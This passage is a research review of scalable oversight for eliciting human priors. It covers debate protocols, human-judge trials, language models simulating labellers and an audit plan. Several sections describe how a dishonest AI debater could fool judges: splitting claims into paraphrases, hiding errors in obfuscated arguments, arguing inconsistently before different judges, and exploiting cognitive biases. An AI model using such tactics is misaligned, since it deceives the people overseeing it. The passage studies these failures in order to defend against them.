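The uncertainty is also large when people are nearly sure of each claim. Suppose Z has 1,000 claims, each with a 99% probability of being true, and every pair has a 98.01% probability of both being true, as it would if the claims were independent. If all the claims really are independent, the chance that all of Z is true is about 0.00004. But the same judgments would fit a text that has a 9% chance of coming from an author who makes no mistakes and otherwise comes from one who makes eleven, or occasionally ten, in random places. The chance that all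 of Z is true is then 9%, a difference of 7.6 nats in log probability. The judgments would also fit a text that certainly contains a mistake.

### Claims that shade into one another

People could judge Z one block at a time and multiply the results if it consisted of separate blocks, such as one about dogs and another about tomatoes, but Irving argues that no such blocks exist. He expects Z to be a network that produces statements on request, not a fixed text. It might produce the statements that a husky looks quite like a wolf, that it is very similar to a wolf, and that it is closely related to wolves, and continue in small steps to the statement that tomatoes are usually red.

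Suppose each statement has a probability of 0.9. The ones about wolves are nearly equivalent, so the chance that they are all true is also about 0.9. Adding the one about tomatoes lowers it to about 0.8. But wherever we draw a border between dogs and tomatoes, two statements with almost the same meaning will end up on opposite sides. We also can't assume that each statement depends on only a few others, because the network can always produce another paraphrase.

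Debaters could exploit this. A debater who wanted a low prior could present 100 paraphrases of one claim about wolves as separate claims and multiply their probabilities, getting 0.00003 instead of 0.9. This 10.4-nat error would be enough to erase the wolf guidebook's lead of about 9 nats. A person who saw only two or three of the paraphrases at a time would have to trust the debater about the rest.

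Irving also worries about inconsistencies that no single debate would reveal. Suppose the average weight of a husky must fall into one of twenty bands. A debater could argue in twenty separate debates, one for each band, that the band has a probability of 10%. Each claim seems reasonable, but the probabilities add up to 200%. Irving takes a policy example from the economist Tyler Cowen. Suppose economic stimulus makes sense only if supply responds strongly to prices, and a higher minimum wage makes sense only if it doesn't. A debater could win the case for both policies by always arguing them before different judges.

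Imitative generalization might do better than ordinary debate here, because it needs an estimate for Z as a whole. Developers could sample the probabilities a network gives to many related claims and penalize the network if those probabilities add up to too much. Evan Hubinger, who published Irving's notes, suggested letting debaters point out what their opponent would have argued on another question. His suggestion would catch the stimulus and minimum-wage case, but not an inconsistency spread over so many claims that nobody could show it to a person.

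### A weaker assumption

Irving hopes a weaker assumption might be enough, namely that the probability of Z can be computed from the probabilities of all groups of n claims, for some small n. The dice example shows that this can't hold for every set of claims, but it holds for some important kinds. Suppose A, B and C each mean that some quantity is above its median, and the three quantities jointly follow a bell curve. Judgments about pairs then determine the probability that all three claims are true, and a probability of 1/4 for each pair implies 1/8 for all three. Under Irving's weaker assumption, Z can contain any number of related claims, provided they are related in a simple enough way.

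The choice of groups could also help. If we know where someone wandering at random was at noon, knowing their morning route doesn't help us predict where they will be in the evening. A well-chosen claim might separate parts of Z in the same way. For example, once people have settled whether breeders developed huskies to pull sleds, passages on Arctic trade may no longer matter to a claim about the dogs' build.

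Irving admits he doesn't know how to state the assumption precisely. Shah objected that it is probably only approximately true, and that AI systems would eventually be able to find arguments that exploit the exceptions. Shah suggested considering larger groups of claims as AI improves, but people can't hold many more claims in mind just because AI is more capable.

Irving replied that an exception needn't be a serious weakness. Computers round off numbers, but for some algorithms mathematicians can prove that the error never exceeds a certain limit, so no input, however cleverly chosen, can exceed it. If the error in the prior had a similar limit, developers could ignore any lead smaller than that. The wolf guidebook's lead of 9 nats would still count if the limit were 5 nats, but not if it were 10. Nobody has found such a limit for the prior, and Irving said he wasn't sure that learning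 the prior would work.

### Obfuscated arguments

A debater can also win by splitting an easy question into hard ones. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to find its factors. The debater divides the possible values of the smaller factor into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains it. The honest opponent knows that one of these claims is false but not which, so has to challenge one at random, with a one in ten chance of being right. The debater then divides the chosen range into ten more, and after six rounds the opponent has one chance in a million of having found the flaw.

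Barnes described this problem in 2020, and it had also arisen in experiments without anyone planning it. It is a serious threat to any debate about a large Z, where an error can hide among billions of claims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues try to prevent it by changing what the opponent has to do. One AI, the prover, still splits the claim into parts, but the other, the estimator, only has to give probabilities:

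1. The prover splits a claim into a few subclaims.
2. The estimator gives a probability to each combination of true and false subclaims.
3. The prover picks a subclaim and bets that its probability is too high or too low, or declines to bet.
4. The prover splits that subclaim and the estimator gives new probabilities. The prover wins the bet if these differ from the old probability in the predicted direction.
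5. After several rounds, the debate reaches something a person can check, and the person's answer decides the last and largest bet.

In the example, the estimator gives each range a 90% chance of containing no factor. If the prover picks a range at random and bets that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so on average it gains nothing. The prover can profit only by knowing something about the subclaims that the estimator's probabilities don't reflect. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator with not too much more computing power than the prover can always find probabilities on which a dishonest prover gains almost nothing. The computation the estimator needs grows about eightfold with each additional subclaim in a split, so the splits have to be small.

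The opposite danger is that an estimator could defeat an honest prover's true argument by doubting each part a little. The proof therefore assumes stability, which means that if each subclaim has at most a small chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong, for some fixed number ρ. Suppose two thirds of studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion is that most studies do. One sixth of all studies, or a quarter of the favourable ones, would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. A July 2026 version corrects a mistake that three of the authors found in the original definition of stability.

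Arguments that need every part to be true are less stable, and Shah's procedure produces such arguments. If a debater defends a figure for Z by defending one figure for each half, an error in either half undermines the total, so ρ is 2. The theorem guarantees an honest prover an average payoff of only 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of rounds. With 36 halvings, that is 1/2³⁷, or about one 140-billionth of the stake in the final bet, which is too small to affect training. Prover-estimator debate is therefore better suited to conclusions that rest on a lot of separate evidence than to the claim that every part of a huge text is right.

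The protocol rejects an unstable argument even if it is true. This is a sensible precaution when deciding whether to trust a program. But for a prior, rating a theory too low is as much an error as rating it too high, and the protocol would give low ratings to theories whose parts all depend on each other. The honest prover must also know the answers to its own subclaims. That may hold for software, but it is doubtful when a subclaim concerns what people would find plausible.

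### Tolerating systematic human error

The prover-estimator proof assumes that the person's final answer is correct. In *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, a talk on his work at the UK AI Security Institute, Konstantinos Voudouris points out that debaters can steer an argument towards questions that judges systematically get wrong. He proposes juries as a partial remedy but warns that they can make an error worse if the jurors share it.

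Irving (2025) proposes a different remedy in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. He assumes that people are wrong about at most a small fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. One debater, Alice, argues for a claim. The other, Bob, may replace people's answers to up to that fraction of questions with anything he likes. If Alice can still win, her argument doesn't depend on any small set of human judgments, including the ones that are wrong.

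Bob has to select the questions before the debate begins, or he could reject whichever answers hurt him. The full list would be too long to write down, so Irving would save a copy of Bob at the start. Whenever the debate reached a question for a person, the copy would decide whether Bob could change the answer. Developers would also test the copy on randomly chosen questions to make sure it didn't reject too many answers.

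The difficulty is deciding which questions to count when measuring how often people are wrong. People might be wrong about 1% of the questions they normally encounter, but trained debaters could learn to ask mostly questions from that 1%. Developers can observe which questions the debaters ask, but they can't learn from this alone how often people get those questions wrong.

Wei Dai asked in a comment how to set ε by experiment, since many of the questions have no known answer to compare with people's answers. Irving suggested that developers could sometimes get better answers by spending more, for example on teams of experts with plenty of time, and then measure how often ordinary judges' answers differ from the experts'. They could also raise ε until the system stopped making progress on useful work, then lower it slightly. Irving conceded that this second option "isn't amazing", since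 it bases ε on whether the system still makes progress and not on how often people are wrong.

Another objection in the comments is that Bob needs to change only the answers that bear on the question at issue, which may be a tiny fraction of them. This would be a severe problem for a large Z. With 67 billion claims and an ε of 1%, Bob could reject people's answers about 670 million claims. That is surely enough to cover everything in Z about huskies, so Alice could never establish that the wolf guidebook is more plausible than the snow guidebook. To prevent this, developers would need a separate limit for each subject, and therefore an estimate of people's error rate on each.

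Comparing judges with experts could work rather well for priors, because a panel of experts who have thought carefully is a reasonable standard even where no answer is known. But the comparison would miss any error that the experts shared with everyone else.

### Trials of debate with human judges

*AI safety via debate* (2018), which introduced debate, notes that prior beliefs might be a problem, because if one debater opens with a false statement that the judge already believes, there might be no argument that could change the judge's mind. Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer, often a wrong one, and the judge can question it.

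Debate has done best when the debaters can read something the judge can't. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), human judges chose between two answers to a question about a story they hadn't read, while debaters quoted from it. They chose the wrong answer in 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies. Most errors in debates happened because the honest debater performed poorly, usually by choosing weak quotations. Errors in consultancies happened mostly because the judges failed to get the key evidence out of the AI.

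*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reports an earlier experiment of the same kind and sorts judges' mistakes by cause. In 29% of the debates that judges got wrong, the dishonest debater appealed to a false intuition of the judge. In 25%, the judge stopped the debate after one round. More patience would help with early stopping but probably not with false intuitions, which matters here because a prior consists largely of intuitions that nobody has checked.

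*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) studied judges with strong mainstream or sceptical beliefs about COVID-19 as they assessed factual claims about it. Both groups were more accurate and abandoned correct answers less often after debates than after consultancies. Consultancy tended to make judges more confident whether or not they were right.

The largest recent trial, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), recruited 507 people. It covered ten technologies about which people's beliefs are weak, such as supersonic aircraft and quantum computers. About half of the participants began with a mistaken general belief, for example that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Each participant chose between two specific statements, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and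 then chose again. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated, each taking three turns of up to 100 words.

| Format | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51% | 49% |
| Debate | 41% | 58% |
| Debate, then a question on a related point | 51% | 58% |
| Majority vote of a group after debate | 43% | 63% |
| Vote weighted by confidence after debate | 46% | 65% |

The improvements after debate and for both kinds of vote are statistically reliable. But the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, which left it more room to improve. The percentages correspond to 92 judges for debate and 80 for consultancy, so the nine-point difference between their final scores could easily be due to chance. A final accuracy of 58% is also low, and a network trained on such choices would learn a gap of only 0.3 nats between the true and false statements.

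Judges' confidence predicted their accuracy to some extent. Those who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right 75% of the time, but they made up only 28% of the sample. Groups that read a debate and then discussed it were 63% accurate before the discussion and 62% after. Developers who wanted several opinions on each claim could therefore skip the discussion and let people vote.

### Debaters who manipulate the judge

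These debaters weren't trying to exploit known biases. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) gave 369 people debates about detective stories in which one side accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches to add jargon, length, logical fallacies or repeated appeals to an early impression, without changing the facts of the story.

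These changes shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2) towards the manipulated side, whether or not that side was right. The estimates for the four methods ranged from 7 to 11 points, but there were too few judges to establish an effect for any single method. In an otherwise evenly balanced debate, a shift of this size would teach a network to favour the manipulated side by about 0.35 nats.

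Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six language models and had moved none of them the other way. This selection probably made the effect larger than an ordinary long-winded speech would produce. But training that rewards debaters for winning makes the same kind of selection many more times, so trained debaters may have a larger effect than the 8.6-point shift found here.

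### Trusting the assistant

People can also misuse an assistant meant to help them. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people who discussed hard questions with a language model did better than either people or the model alone. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the conversations. On questions of factual knowledge, people who answered correctly had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. Accuracy was highest when people sent no messages.

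Recchia and colleagues suspect that many people answered questions themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise trusted the model. Suppose a person knows 30 answers out of 100, and the model gets 70% right, both on those 30 and on the rest. The person will get 30 right without help and another 49 by copying the model, for a total of 79. That is more than either would get alone, even though the person never found a mistake in the model's answers. The advantage disappears once the model can correctly answer every question the person can, which is the situation AI assistance is supposed to address. The pattern didn't appear for questions about long stories, where people had no knowledge of their own to use.

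The two new experiments used questions that few participants could answer alone. In the smaller one, 192 people discussed four questions each with GPT-3.5. They were right 69% of the time, but would have been right 75% if they had always accepted the model's answers. People who also saw a short argument for each possible answer scored 73%. The extended version of the study, *Confirmation bias* (2025), reports that these arguments did improve accuracy on the questions the model got wrong.

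In the main experiment, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban (an invented language) over several weeks. For each question, they gave a probability on a slider, saw GPT-4's answer, gave a second probability, researched the question online for about 20 minutes, and gave a final probability. They knew the model was usually but not always right. Half of them also received six research questions from the model, meant to help them check its answer.

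People with the research questions were right 73% of the time and people without them 74%, while the model was right 75% of the time. So people who spent twenty minutes checking the model's answers were no more accurate than if they had simply trusted it. When the model was wrong, people became more confident in its answer after their research. Many took the lack of a clear contradiction as a sign that the answer was right. Experts who looked at the questions the model had got wrong thought only 39% of its research questions were likely to help.

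These models are now far out of date. A current one would give better advice, but because it would be right more often, people would have even more reason to trust it and less practice at finding its mistakes. When developers elicit a prior, labellers might learn the assistant's assessment of a guidebook and report that instead of their own belief. Developers could reduce this risk by asking for a rating before showing the assessment, but that is possible only if the labeller can understand the guidebook without help.

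Assisted judgments are also slow. Each takes 20 minutes, so a person can make 24 in an eight-hour day, about as many as the members of an expert panel. The 5,088 answers in the main experiment took roughly 1,700 hours of research.

### Trials of plausibility

All these trials score people on questions with known answers. Carro and colleagues explain that without such answers, researchers can see whether a debate changed people's minds but not whether it improved their judgment. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) used subjective questions, but the judge was a language model. Nobody seems to have published a trial in which people with AI help judged how plausible a hypothesis was before seeing the data.

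Success on factual questions may not carry over to that task. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack, and less when it has to change a belief they already hold, such as a prior. If the new facts debaters supply are also in D, the search will count that evidence twice.

Researchers could test assisted judgments of plausibility without knowing the right answers, by using texts short enough to read in full. Two guidebooks of 200 claims each come to about 6,000 words, which takes 24 minutes to read. One group of people could read both, think about them overnight and say how much more plausible one is than the other. Another group would see only the dozen or so claims that AI debaters chose. If the debate works, the two groups should give similar answers.

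The researchers could also hide problems in the guidebooks, such as ten paraphrases of one claim, or three claims that are compatible in pairs but can't all be true. Adding or removing these problems should change the second group's ratings as much as the first group's. If it doesn't, the debaters can't help people judge 200 claims and are unlikely to help them judge 67 billion. If it does, the researchers could repeat the test with longer guidebooks until people can no longer read them in full.

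## Language models standing in for people

A language model can rate thousands of short guidebooks in the time a labeller takes to read one. Developers could ask a model for its own prior, tell it to answer as a particular person would, or train it on a modest number of human judgments and have it predict the rest, as Barnes's imitation models do. Only the last two methods aim at the human prior. Much of the research has been on models' own priors, because statisticians want those for everyday work. Mikkola and colleagues report that few statisticians elicit priors from experts, partly because they lack good tools.

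### Asking a model for its own prior

In *AutoElicit*, Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2024) used language models to produce a prior for a linear model that detects urinary infections in people with dementia from sensors in their homes. The linear model multiplies each sensor reading by a weight and adds up the results, and the prior gives the probability of each possible weight before anyone has seen a diagnosis. The researchers asked the language models for a mean and a standard deviation for each weight, using 100 wordings of the request, and combined the answers. With this prior, the infection model needed about 15 diagnoses to match the best accuracy of a model that started from a standard, uninformative prior, and it reached that accuracy 220 days earlier in the study. The data were private, so the language models couldn't have memorized them.

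However, an uninformative prior is easy to beat. In *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, Zou and Liu (2026) compared language models' priors with the best of several statistical priors, some of which adjust their width to the data. They tested a small Google model's prior on 18 problems chosen by a fixed rule, with 20 examples each. The prior reduced the prediction error by 1.7% to 7.4% on six problems, increased it by 8.8% to 57% on four, and made little difference on the other eight. For New York house sales after the model's training, the prior reduced the error by 5.8% with 20 examples, but it had no advantage with 100.

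Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) found a similar value for such priors in *OpenEstimate*. They asked six models about 178 statistics, such as the average weight of American adults with diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood, and found the answers worth about as much as five observations. That would add almost nothing where D has billions of relevant examples, but it could decide a question on which D has none.

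Comparisons with human experts are rare. *Had enough of experts?* (Selby, Iwashita and colleagues, 2024) compared models' priors about typical results in psychology with those of six researchers. The models' priors for correlations had little in common with the researchers', and telling a model to play a specialist in a particular subfield had no noticeable effect. *HapBO* (2026) reports that a language model's prior gave no improvement over the standard method in an optimization task from neuroscience. When a human expert added one informative sentence, the search reached the standard method's final result in fewer than half the queries.

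Models are also overconfident, at least as much as people are. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) asked eleven models for 95% intervals on 400 questions about health, personality and jobs. Depending on the model and its settings, the intervals contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time. Letting a model reason for longer didn't reliably help, but larger models did better. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 43%, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 reached only 10%. Both are about a year old, so current models may do better.

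A language model's stated prior, like a person's, may not reflect its knowledge. Capstick and colleagues inferred a prior from predictions GPT-3.5 made directly. On all five medical datasets, it differed from the prior the model gave when asked. They suspect the model failed to use its knowledge when predicting, but couldn't rule out that the stated prior misrepresented that knowledge.

If D is a large part of the internet, a language model has probably already trained on much of it, so the search would count that evidence twice, as it would with labellers who had studied photographs of huskies. Developers could train a separate model on text that excludes D, but it would know less.

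### Twenty answers with one mistake

Researchers can easily ask a model the same question many times, but Zou and Liu found that the average of 20 answers was no more accurate than one answer. The errors were correlated at 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated answers, rewordings of the question and models from different companies.

If every answer has an error with variance σ², and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the average of K answers has an error variance of

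σ² [ρ + (1 − ρ)/K]

When ρ is 0.95, averaging 20 answers reduces the typical error by 2.4%, and averaging infinitely many would reduce it by 2.5%. A statistician who treated the 20 answers as independent would expect a 78% reduction, and would become increasingly certain of the wrong value as more answers were added.

Much of the shared error arose because Zou and Liu asked for the effect of each feature with the others held fixed, and the models tended to give its effect alone. For example, the number of rooms in a house predicts its price well on its own but may add little once we know the size, because bigger houses have more rooms. Imitative generalization uses similar conditional judgments about how plausible a claim is if the rest of the guidebook is true.

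The models had useful knowledge. Zou and Liu derived three problems from formulas in physics and economics, and did not show the model the formulas. The model got the direction of every real effect right and gave zero to every irrelevant feature. But it got the sizes of those effects wrong, and a log prior depends on sizes.

### Cooke's weights for a panel of models

If models differ in quality, developers could weight them as Cooke weights experts. Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, weighted seven models this way on MMLU-Pro, a test of exam questions with up to ten options. They replaced the accuracy score in Cooke's classical model with a simpler one, the average log probability a model gave to the right answers on calibration questions in the same subject. A model's weight is proportional to e raised to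 that average, so a model that averages −0.6 gets 1.6 times the weight of one that averages −1.1.

| Method | Correct answers | Wrong with over 70% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 88.0% | 3.3% |
| Cooke-style weights | 87.8% | 1.8% |
| Majority vote | 84.2% | 5.0% |
| Equal weights | 83.8% | 1.8% |

The weighted panel was about as accurate as its best member but made fewer confident mistakes. Accuracy rose from 85.9% with five calibration questions per subject to 87.4% with fifty, so even a small set was useful. Weighting helped most when Zheng and Zhang added artificial experts that were confidently wrong about economics. With three real models and five of these artificial experts, the weighted panel got 89% of economics questions right, compared with 67% under equal weights.

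Unlike exam questions, questions about a guidebook's plausibility have no answer key. Developers could use people's judgments instead and give the most weight to the models that best predict them. This would favour models that match people over models that are accurate, and it still couldn't remove an error that all the models share.

### Chains of answers from a model

Researchers have also run iterated learning on language models, with each answer supplying the data for the next question. In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) ran 100 chains of 12 steps on GPT-4 for each topic. GPT-4's most common answers about life spans, film takings and four other everyday quantities matched people's, although Zhu and Griffiths could compare them only by eye, with published graphs.

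People overestimate how long pharaohs reigned. GPT-4's answers as a whole were closer to the historical record, which makes them a worse imitation of human answers.

For coins, GPT-4's chains converged on an odd prior in which most coins land heads nearly always or nearly never. Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, showed that a model with no prior at all can produce this pattern. Suppose a model always predicts the proportion it has just seen, so that after 7 heads in 10 flips it predicts 70 in 100. The computer then simulates 10 flips of a coin with a 70% chance of heads, and may get 8. The proportion drifts this way until it reaches 0 or 10 heads in 10, where it stays. If the chains start at 3 heads in 10, 30% of them end with all heads, and if they start at 7, 70% do.

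If final results reflect a genuine prior, they should not depend on the starting point, so Cui and Yu varied it. GPT-4o-mini's results did depend on it, much as expected from the drift. Claude 3.5 Sonnet settled around 50% heads from every starting point. On life spans, the starting point did not affect the final results of any model they tested. Developers can run this check cheaply on any model, and could run it on people too.

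### Simulated people

A developer might instead tell a model to answer as a retired nurse from Ohio would, and repeat this for a thousand invented labellers. The simplest danger is that all thousand give much the same answers. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) compared people's and models' final beliefs with those that Bayes' rule implies from their own stated priors. People's errors varied widely and went in opposite directions for men and women, while two language models' errors clustered near zero and went in the same direction for both.

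Simulated labellers whose answers vary too little would hide disagreements that matter. If one in three real labellers finds the snow guidebook more plausible but the simulated labellers all prefer the wolf guidebook, developers will see no reason to run a separate search for each group. This could easily happen, judging by the 21 models whose answers covered only 41% of people's preferences.

Simulations of real individuals have more information to work from. In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model, which then answered survey questions as each person. Its answers matched people's answers 85% as well as their own did when they retook the survey two weeks later. However, the questions were about attitudes and behaviour, which people say a good deal about when they talk about their lives for two hours,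 and the interviews probably included nothing about how breeds get their names.

How often people repeat their own choices is the right standard for judging a model that stands in for them, but a model's score can be hard to interpret. In the small retest of chatbot comparisons, people repeated 68% of their choices, which implied that they chose the option they didn't really prefer about 20% of the time. A model that always picked the option a person really preferred would match 80% of that person's choices, while a perfect simulation of the person, including their errors, would match only 68%. A score of 68% could therefore come from a perfect simulation or a mediocre predictor, and developers would have to ask the same people twice to find out which.

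### Models trained on human choices

In *Centaur* (2024), Marcel Binz and colleagues fine-tuned an open language model, Llama 3.1 70B, on records of psychological experiments to model human judgment. According to Helmholtz Munich's *AI that thinks like us*, the records contain over ten million decisions by more than 60,000 people in 160 experiments. The resulting model predicted individual choices better than existing cognitive models in 159 of the 160 experiments.

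Critics mostly dispute what this means. *Centaur: A model without a theory* welcomes the data but rejects the suggestion that the model is a step towards a unified theory of cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions whether matching people's behaviour is evidence that a model thinks like them, and recommends carefully examining the model's training data. An imitation model doesn't need to think like a person as long as it predicts the ratings, so developers could accept both criticisms and still use it.

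Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, raise the more practical objection that the model is fundamentally limited in understanding instructions. If it has learned which answers tend to follow which patterns in the data, it may predict well on familiar experiments while making little use of the instructions participants were given. When Live Science published *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, Binz's team had not responded to questions about the criticism.

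For imitative generalization this would be a serious fault, since a guidebook is a set of instructions. If someone changes "looks like a wolf" to "looks like a sheep", labellers will give the husky photographs very different ratings. A model that had mainly learned which photographs people call huskies would hardly change its predictions, so developers couldn't use the data to tell a good guidebook from a bad one. Developers should test for this by changing single words in guidebooks and checking that the predicted ratings change as people's ratings do.

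### Whether the scheme goes in a circle

Imitative generalization is meant to replace a network's way of generalizing with a human one. If a network then supplies most of the judgments that should come from humans, the scheme seems circular.

The objection nearly succeeds against a model's own prior, which is whatever training on a lot of text happened to produce. Barnes would let amplified humans adopt such a prior, but AI's good record at forecasting the next year is weak evidence about which explanation of D will hold on D*.

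An imitation model is in a better position as long as it only fills gaps in human ratings. Suppose developers have 10,000 guidebooks, people rate a random 2,000, and a network predicts ratings for the other 8,000. The network only has to generalize from a random sample to the rest of the same pool. Developers can check its predictions by having people rate 500 of the remaining guidebooks, which will show whether the network's bias makes it wrong on many of them. Even the simplest version of Christiano's proposal relies on this kind of gap-filling.

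The objection holds once the search leaves the pool. Suppose nearly all the absurd guidebooks that people have rated mention the weather. A network may learn that guidebooks mentioning weather are implausible, which fits the ratings as well as the real reason does. If the search then finds a guidebook that never mentions weather but defines a husky as any animal photographed above a patch of white, the network rates it highly. This is the same kind of mistake that the original network made about huskies, and it happens for the same reason.

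A statistical guarantee fails at the same point. Hobor and colleagues corrected their models' intervals using conformal prediction. They set aside 30% of the questions and measured how far each estimate was from the truth, relative to the width of its interval. They then widened the intervals for the remaining questions by the factor that would have covered 95% of those errors. Coverage came close to 95% in most cases. The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which roughly means that the new questions could just as well have been the ones set aside.

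A search violates this assumption by design, because it selects guidebooks for their high scores. Even if the imitation model's intervals contain people's real ratings for 95% of 100,000 guidebooks, they miss the ratings for the other 5,000. Those 5,000 could include all of the 100 highest-scoring guidebooks, which are the only ones that matter for the search.

Barnes's remedy is to collect new ratings during the search. This works if the ratings arrive before the search has gone far using only the model's predictions, and if people can still judge what the search has found. When Z has grown into several billion annotated weights, nobody can supply the ratings, so the network's bias determines the result.

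### An audit with sample sizes

When a guidebook is short enough for people to read, developers can measure how closely an imitation model matches human judgments. The plan below assumes that nine people judge each pair, at the 74 cents per judgment that one project paid. It also assumes that the search runs for 110 rounds, as in the earlier estimate for a guidebook of 1,000 claims.

| Check | Sample | What it can establish |
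|---|---|---|
| Random pairs from the starting pool | 700 pairs, 6,300 judgments | The model's agreement with the majority, to within 3 percentage points if it is near 80% |
| The same people asked again a week later | 700 judgments | How often people repeat their own choices, to within 3.5 points |
| New pairs from each round of the search | 150 pairs, 1,350 judgments a round | A fall in agreement from 80% to 65%, about 95% of the time |
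| High-scoring guidebooks, each paired with a much earlier version | 300 pairs, 2,700 judgments | That the model badly overrates fewer than 1% of such guidebooks, if people find no case among the 300 |

The whole audit takes about 158,000 judgments and costs about $117,000. Nearly all of the money goes on the checks in each round, but the search needs fresh ratings anyway, and developers can add the judgments from the checks to the training data after using them to score the model. Scoring has to come first because a model that has already trained on a pair will look better on it than it is.

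With the usual 5% test, chance alone would make agreement seem to fall in about three of the 110 rounds, so developers should draw a second sample before stopping the search. If agreement falls in the second sample too, they should go back to the last round that passed, collect ratings of the new kind of guidebook and retrain.

Random checks are a poor way to find rare weaknesses. Ruling out a phrase that fools the model in one guidebook in a million would take about three million clean checks, while a search guided by the scores may find the phrase in an afternoon. The last check therefore covers only guidebooks the search has already pushed to the top. The comparison with much earlier versions also catches small errors that build up.

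A model can agree with people about which guidebook is better and still misjudge how much better it is. To check this, developers could measure people's preferences in nats on 400 pairs of guidebooks, by counting how many imaginary photographs it takes to change their minds, and compare them with the model's. If the model's errors on single pairs have a standard deviation of 2 nats, 400 pairs would be enough to estimate its average error to within 0.2 nats. Developers should record the average error separately for long and short guidebooks, and for confident and cautious ones, since errors that cancel in the overall average may not cancel in the guidebooks the search selects.

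The audit compares the model with what people report, so a model that has learned their bias toward vivid detail will pass. To catch this, developers could include some of the pairs suggested earlier for paying labellers, in which one guidebook is a copy of the other with a claim removed. A model that ranks the longer guidebook higher is wrong, even if every labeller agrees with it.
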